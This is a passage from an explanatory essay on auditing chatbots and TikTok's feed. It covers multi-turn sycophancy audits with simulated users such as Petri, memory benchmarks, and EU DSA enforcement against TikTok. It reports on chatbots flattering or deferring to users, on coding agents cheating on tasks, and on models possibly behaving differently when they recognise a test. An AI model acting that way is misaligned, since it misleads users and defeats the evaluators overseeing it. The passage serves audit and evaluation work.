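Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison is more recent and much broader. They sent 60 opening messages, one for each leaning on each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. This is evidence against the idea that competition for users is making chatbots steadily more flattering. However, the comparison covers only first replies, so it would not detect models that become sycophantic only later in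 a conversation.

### Audits in which a model plays the user

Testing thousands of long conversations by hand would be slow, so auditors increasingly have one language model play the user. A widely used tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released in October 2025. An audit with Petri runs as follows:

1. The auditor describes in ordinary language what to investigate. One built-in description, in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, concerns sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode.
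2. A language model turns this into a scenario, invents the user and talks to the system under test over many turns. It can also simulate tools that the system tries to use.
3. A third model scores each conversation for sycophancy, deception and other behaviours, and people read the most worrying ones.

Petri can also roll a conversation back to an earlier point and continue it differently. If the chatbot has no memory beyond the conversation, the auditor can start from exactly the same history twice and change one message. This has been difficult in audits of feeds. On TikTok, researchers had to clone accounts to come close to it.

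The first trial covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the audits more realistic. Anthropic has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI has also expanded its testing. After the GPT-4o episode, it promised to make sycophancy part of its release checks. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers mental health tests with adversarial simulated users.

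Models can rank differently in single-turn and multi-turn tests. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but in multi-turn conversations it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5. These tests covered harmful requests, not sycophancy, but they are a reason to report single-turn and multi-turn results separately.

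### Checking the simulated user

Simulated users can differ from real people in ways that affect the result. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks, in which an AI agent had to help the user. The simulated users were too cooperative, were rarely frustrated or ambiguous, and gave more positive feedback. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

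The error can also go the other way. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for customer service tasks. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Switching the model that played the user changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English, so an audit could be accurate for some groups and misleading for others.

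These studies measured whether agents completed tasks, so they don't show how much an estimate of sycophancy would change. A simulated user who is too polite may rarely push hard enough to make a chatbot give in, so the audit would understate sycophancy. Instructing the simulated user to be adversarial could make the audit overstate it, because few real users would keep arguing for 25 turns.

Researchers have several ways to check whether simulated users are realistic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) uses about 1,000 real conversations from 16 areas of use to put simulated users in the same situations as real ones, then compares the two groups as a whole. Judging conversations one at a time can miss differences between the groups. For example, if a thousand simulated users were all polite, the group would be unrealistic even though each user was believable.

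Auditors can also check whether a transcript of the audit can pass for a real conversation. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures this with a "realism win rate". For audits of coding agents, the rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent when the auditor model had real codebases, tools and instructions to work with. The rate at which the agents cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, so in this case the less realistic audit had produced about the same result.

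Sycophancy audits have been harder to improve. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator whose single messages were harder to tell from those of real chatbot users. When Petri used it, the full conversations were as easy to identify as tests as before. The remaining clues seemed to be the harmful scenarios and how unnaturally the conversations developed over several turns. Realism matters partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

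### Long conversations and memory

Until recently, most tests of sycophancy used single replies or short exchanges, such as one challenge to a correct answer or a five-turn conversation. *SPINE* (2026) extends this to 25 turns and bases each new challenge on the model's last reply. A fixed script may repeat an argument the model has already answered, but a determined person would look for a better one.

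Longer conversations also make scoring harder, because a reply that comforts an upset user can look like one that agrees with them. *FIGS* (2026) is a benchmark designed to measure sycophancy over several turns without penalising empathy.

Many chatbots now also store facts about the user and use them in later conversations. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different answers because of what they said months ago, which makes these chatbots more like a personalised feed. OpenAI reported that memory had made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general increase.

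*PersistBench* (2026) tests chatbots with factual questions that do not ask for the user's point of view, while the chatbot's memory contains a false belief or an extreme opinion. It identifies three patterns of failure: the model repeats a belief the user once expressed, flatters something the user regards as part of their identity, or defers to the user's claimed expertise. These failures depend on stored memory and can occur without any pressure from the user in the current conversation, so an auditor who tests only a fresh account would miss them.

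*Recalling Too Well* (2026) separates the effect of the history from the effect of the memory system. It asks each question with no context, then with the full earlier conversation, and then with the notes that each of three commercial or open memory systems extracted from that conversation. The measure is

sycophancy = (correct answers that switch to the user's biased option) / (all answers that were correct without context)

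If a model answers 80 questions correctly without context and 20 of those answers switch to the biased option when it has the notes, the switch rate is 25 percent. Comparing this with the rate for the full conversation shows whether condensing the history into notes reduces or increases switching. Some answers would also switch by chance, so the auditor needs a second run without context to estimate how many.

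## From measured exposure to a finding of harm

Suppose an audit finds that weight-loss clips fill 40 percent of the feed on test accounts that finish every such clip. To conclude from this that the app harms teenagers, a reader must make four inferences, any of which could be wrong even if the audit is sound.

| Inference | How it could fail for the fifteen-year-old | Evidence that supports it |
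| --- | --- | --- |
| The test resembles real use | She gets bored after three clips and swipes the rest away | Records that real users donate, or accounts that replay them |
| The algorithm caused the exposure | She searches for the clips herself | Test accounts that differ in one respect, or feeds that researchers switch at random |
| The exposure changed her | She was just as unhappy with her body before the clips appeared | Experiments on real people, with measurements before and after |
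| The change was harmful | She now cooks more and eats better | Clinical measures, such as a screening test for eating disorders |

A black-box audit is mainly evidence that the algorithm caused the exposure, and it can't show changes in the user.

Doubts about the inferences also compound. If each of the four has an 80 percent chance of being right, given that the ones before it are right, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so someone who finds every step fairly convincing should still doubt the conclusion.

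The last inference also involves a value judgement. A questionnaire can show that a girl eats less than she did in spring, but whether this is harmful depends on her health. People will disagree more about milder changes, such as losing an hour a day that she would rather have spent on something else.

Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, advise auditors to turn each abstract risk into a scenario before they measure anything. A scenario names the affected person, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the further impact. In their example, the timeline of a young adult in a personal crisis contains too much content about self-harm, and the further impact is more mental health crises among young adults. The exposure itself counts as the harm here, so an auditor could confirm the harm without measuring anyone's mental health. Meßmer and Degeling say psychological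 or sociological research must accompany the audit to capture effects beyond the platform.

### Rules that the output itself can break

Some laws make the last two inferences unnecessary because the legislature has already decided that a certain output is unacceptable. For example, Article 28(2) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, bans advertising based on profiling (the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests) when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. An auditor who finds such advertising has found a breach, whether or not any teenager bought something or felt worse.

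Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested TikTok against this rule in December 2025 with pairs of test accounts. One account in each pair gave its age as 16 or 17 and the other as 20 or 21. Both had the same gender, a German IP address and the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). After a day of training, the accounts browsed the For You feed for an hour a day over ten days. They watched, liked and bookmarked every video on their topic and skipped the rest.

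The researchers then used a vision-language model to detect advertising in the 7,095 videos the accounts had received, and it found advertising in 1,346. The model distinguished formal advertisements, which TikTok is paid to show, from commercial videos that creators post, with or without a disclosure label. The researchers dropped a fourth pair of accounts, interested in politics, because its videos were too hard to label. On a sample from the other pairs, the model's label for the type of advertisement matched the human annotators' label in about nine cases in ten.

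To measure profiling, Solarova and colleagues calculated

profiling effect = (share of the account's advertisements that match its interest) − (share on that topic among accounts of the same age group with other interests)

The table gives the effect in percentage points, with the number of advertisements each account received in brackets.

| Interest | Formal, minor | Formal, adult | Creators' own, minor | Creators' own, adult |
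| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty | −24 (21) | +16 (6) | +86 (148) | +60 (240) |
| Fitness | none received | +10 (301) | +84 (45) | +67 (233) |
| Gaming | +33 (7) | +14 (208) | +93 (44) | +87 (93) |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with Article 28(2), the DSA's ban on profiled advertising to minors, but that minors still receive highly profiled commercial content that the ban does not cover. The DSA defines an advertisement as something a platform is paid to promote. The ban therefore applies if a cosmetics brand pays TikTok to show a video, but not if it pays an influencer to make the same video.

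The evidence of compliance is weaker than this suggests, because the three minors received only 28 formal advertisements between them. For the gaming account, 3 of 7 matched its interest, compared with 2 of 21 for the other minors. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better than the paper's approximation, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The audit therefore can't rule out profiling of minors in formal advertising. It provides much stronger evidence that TikTok shows minors fewer formal advertisements, at least for fitness, where the adult received 301 and the minor none.

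The large effects for creators' own advertisements are probably a by-product of ordinary personalisation. An account that likes every fitness video will receive mostly fitness videos, and some of those sell protein powder. This still fits the legal definition of profiling, but it doesn't show that TikTok aims sales pitches at minors. Solarova and colleagues want EU law to define advertising by its commercial purpose and to ban profiling minors for any such advertising. To comply, TikTok would have to either detect unlabelled advertisements and remove them from minors' feeds or stop personalising those feeds.

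They go beyond what they measured when they describe the beauty advertisements shown to a 16-year-old's account as a "documented harm pathway", citing other studies that link such content to poor body image. Their audit has no data on body image, and their case for changing the law on profiling doesn't depend on this claim.

### The Commission's case against the For You feed

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the act through the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender system. The Commission had opened the proceedings on 19 February 2024, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. It had also made two other preliminary findings against TikTok earlier in 2026. The first concerned features such as infinite scroll and autoplay (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily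 finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In the second, in July, the Commission objected to the default settings of minors' public accounts.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feedback loop in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. It says this "can be harmful" when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), a blog post that quotes the full press release, gives weight loss as one of the Commission's examples. The system treats repeatedly watching or liking such clips as a sign of interest, even if they distress the user.

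*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the investigation. Officials told journalists that they had deliberately chosen videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, a category one official called "least harmful". Their examples included "what I eat in a day" videos and the SkinnyTok trend, which they said could look harmless one at a time but did damage through repetition. The case was therefore about the sequence of videos, and deleting individual ones would not resolve it.

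The investigators examined roughly 20,000 videos, according to Martin, and took advice from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They also obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, so the investigation went further than a black-box audit. But one official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is plausible for detecting the loop, which academic audits have also done from outside. The documents matter more for the legal question of what TikTok knew about the risk and did about it, which test accounts cannot answer.

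The Commission also judged TikTok's existing safeguards ineffective:

- TikTok's "dispersion" techniques, which are supposed to diversify the feed, do not sufficiently reduce how often similar content appears.
- Refreshing the feed helps only briefly.
- The "not interested" button stops working after a while. In the press release's more cautious wording, it "may not be enough to change the content feed", because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the user's stated choice.

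The finding about the button seems to conflict with the test by Kaplan and colleagues, in which pressing it repeatedly removed most videos on a topic. In some of their runs, however, the topic came back once an account started watching it again. A teenager who presses the button and later lingers over the next clip is closer to the case the Commission describes.

### The remedy and TikTok's answer

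At this stage the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. An official described the case as "addressing a business model". Officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommendations of a major social media platform.

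Dropping viewing time would remove one route into the loop, but likes would remain another. It would also make the feed less accurate for people who have no problem with it, because most users give far more information by watching than by pressing buttons. But outsiders could check compliance by running two accounts with identical likes and stated interests, one of which watches weight-loss clips to the end while the other leaves after two seconds. If TikTok no longer used viewing time, the two feeds should differ no more than those of two accounts that behave identically. As under Article 28(2), nobody would have to prove harm.

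The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. The word "solely" could make the ban hard to enforce. A platform might give a child's stated interests a weight of 1 percent and argue that it no longer relied on engagement alone. Test accounts could show that engagement still dominated the feed, but not that it was the only influence.

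TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says they misrepresent its platform's architecture and its commitment to user safety (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see.

The finding was still preliminary in early December 2026. TikTok can examine the investigation file and reply in writing. The Commission will also consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision with a fine of up to 6 percent of TikTok's worldwide annual turnover.

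### Failing to manage a risk and causing harm

The Commission has accused TikTok of failing to assess a risk adequately and to reduce it effectively, as Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require. A platform can breach these duties without anyone having proved that it harmed a user. A platform that complies can also harm users. If the Commission confirms its finding, the decision will not in itself establish how many teenagers the feed made unhappy, or whether it made any particular teenager unhappy.

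*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) uses the risk assessment TikTok published in 2025 to show how weak such assessments can be. TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" may affect wellbeing even if each video follows the rules. But it rates this risk only as part of a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", which it considers medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. The assessment includes little information about what users receive after watching a first video, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

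Isola mainly objects to the evidence for the lower rating. TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. The dispersion system deals with videos that do not break the rules, so these removals are no evidence that it works. TikTok could remove every prohibited video and still show a teenager five permitted ones in a row on the same theme. TikTok also reports how many people use its controls, but not whether using them changes the feed. It doesn't disclose how much repetition the dispersion system allows.

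Many of these gaps would be easy to fill. TikTok could report how often users of each age receive five or more similar videos within an hour, with dispersion switched on and off. Those figures would show whether the safeguard reduces exposure, but not whether the reduction helps anyone.

The public evidence that this kind of repetition harms people is weaker than the evidence that the loop exists. Psychologists and psychiatrists can judge which videos are likely to distress a vulnerable viewer, but those judgements do not measure the effect on actual viewers. The field experiments on feeds found small average effects at most, and they did not examine teenagers' body image. The internal data the Commission obtained may be more informative.

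A duty that doesn't require proof of harm is defensible, because the most direct experiments on teenagers would be unethical and a regulator that waited for their results might never act. The objection is that such a duty can lead to a costly redesign that makes no one healthier. A gradual rollout would partly answer this objection. If TikTok gave the new feed to a random half of its users first and measured the wellbeing of both halves, everyone would learn whether the change was worth making.

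### The safety feature that TikTok withheld

TikTok has reportedly already run an experiment of this general kind. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal TikTok review showing that the company had a control group of about 10 percent of its users, from whom it withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment* (Bell, 2026) reported in August that US senators were demanding answers from the company.

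If TikTok assigned people to this group at random, as the term "control group" suggests, a comparison with everyone else could show what outside audits can't:

- It would measure the safeguard's effect on the feeds of real people, without an invented rule for how they behave.
- It could continue for months or years, and on people's phones.
- It could show effects on the users themselves, if TikTok also recorded outcomes such as searches for help, late-night use or answers to a wellbeing survey.
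- It would be large enough to detect rare harms.

The last advantage is probably the most important. Suppose a serious outcome affects 3 in 10,000 users without the safeguard and 2 in 10,000 with it. By the sample-size formula used for the hiring filter, an experiment needs about 392,000 people per group to detect the difference. Researchers could hardly recruit that many people without a platform's help. TikTok could do it easily, since Solarova and colleagues put its audience in the EU alone at 169 million people a month.

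But even a perfect comparison would not show why one person died. If the outcome were twice as common in the control group, half of the cases there would be in excess of the number expected with the safeguard, but the data could not identify which ones. The comparison would also measure only the effect of the safeguard, not the recommender's whole effect, because both groups used the same recommender in other respects. And if TikTok recorded only watch time and clicks, it may have learned little about anyone's mental health.

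The ethics of the experiment are more complicated than the senators' word "sinister" suggests. TikTok needed a control group to find out whether the safeguard worked, and the Commission now criticises it for relying on safeguards that don't work. Companies also routinely introduce features to some users before others. The stronger objections concern consent, the size of the control group and how long the experiment ran. Ten percent of TikTok's European audience would be nearly 17 million people, about 40 times as many as the calculation above requires. Once TikTok had good evidence that the feature reduced exposure to harmful subjects, it had little reason to keep withholding the feature, especially from minors.

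### Audits and data access under the DSA

The DSA gives outsiders two ways to check on very large platforms, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires the platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 40 requires them to share data. Researchers can request data that is publicly accessible on the platform, and vetted researchers can apply through a national regulator for internal data, including data that helps to assess whether safeguards work. In principle, vetted researchers could request data such as the results from TikTok's control group.

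Neither duty has worked very well so far. An earlier review of the published audit reports, cited by Solarova and colleagues, found that auditors rely mostly on methods from financial reporting and IT controls. Those methods suit systems that change little from year to year. An auditor who uses them might confirm that TikTok has a dispersion system and a procedure for updating it, without running a single test account to see whether the feed becomes more varied. Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023 that a lack of clear guidelines could lead to "audit-washing", where platforms use audits to legitimise what they are already doing.

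Access to data has also been slow to arrive. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access to public data, according to Bot Mutiny. That December, TikTok made binding commitments that ended a dispute about advertising transparency.

Test accounts may breach a platform's terms of service, so their legal position is uncertain. Solarova and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) permits them for research on systemic risks. A platform could dispute this, because the provision covers access to publicly accessible data and doesn't mention test accounts. Researchers who rely on that reading take some legal risk, though probably less than the American auditors of 2014 faced.

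### Secret tests

The Commission says it spent two and a half years building its testing infrastructure and must keep its specific methods secret, or platforms would learn to game them. The concern is realistic. Meta removed the scam advertisements that Japanese regulators were likely to find. If TikTok knew which topics the Commission's accounts watched and when, it could similarly diversify the feeds of accounts that behave that way without changing anyone else's.

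But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the work. The 20,000 videos, for example, could be 1,000 shown to each of 20 accounts or ten shown to each of 2,000. Twenty long histories could reveal a rabbit hole but would be a small sample of users, while 2,000 short ones would be a better sample but too brief to reveal much repetition. Outsiders also can't tell whether the accounts finished every sad video or behaved more like ordinary teenagers, or what baseline the investigators used. Mosnar and colleagues got completely different findings when they measured the same TikTok feeds in different ways, so these choices could decide the result.

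Solarova and colleagues, by contrast, published their analysis code and described their accounts' behaviour in detail. Readers can therefore see that the study's evidence of compliance depends on 28 advertisements. TikTok could also use the description to recognise accounts that like and bookmark every video on a single topic.

TikTok's right to examine the investigation file provides some check on the Commission, because the company has a strong incentive to look for mistakes that hurt its case. But it has no incentive to point out errors in its own favour, and researchers who want to run the same test on Instagram or YouTube can't read the file.

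The Commission could disclose more without letting platforms anticipate the test. In the hidden audit by Godinot and colleagues, the procedure is public and only the choice of queries is secret. For a feed, the Commission could publish the rule its accounts follow, how it labels videos and the baseline, but keep the topics, dates and account names secret. It could also deposit a sealed test plan with an independent body before each investigation, to be opened after the final decision. Anyone could then check that the investigators hadn't changed their measure after seeing the results.
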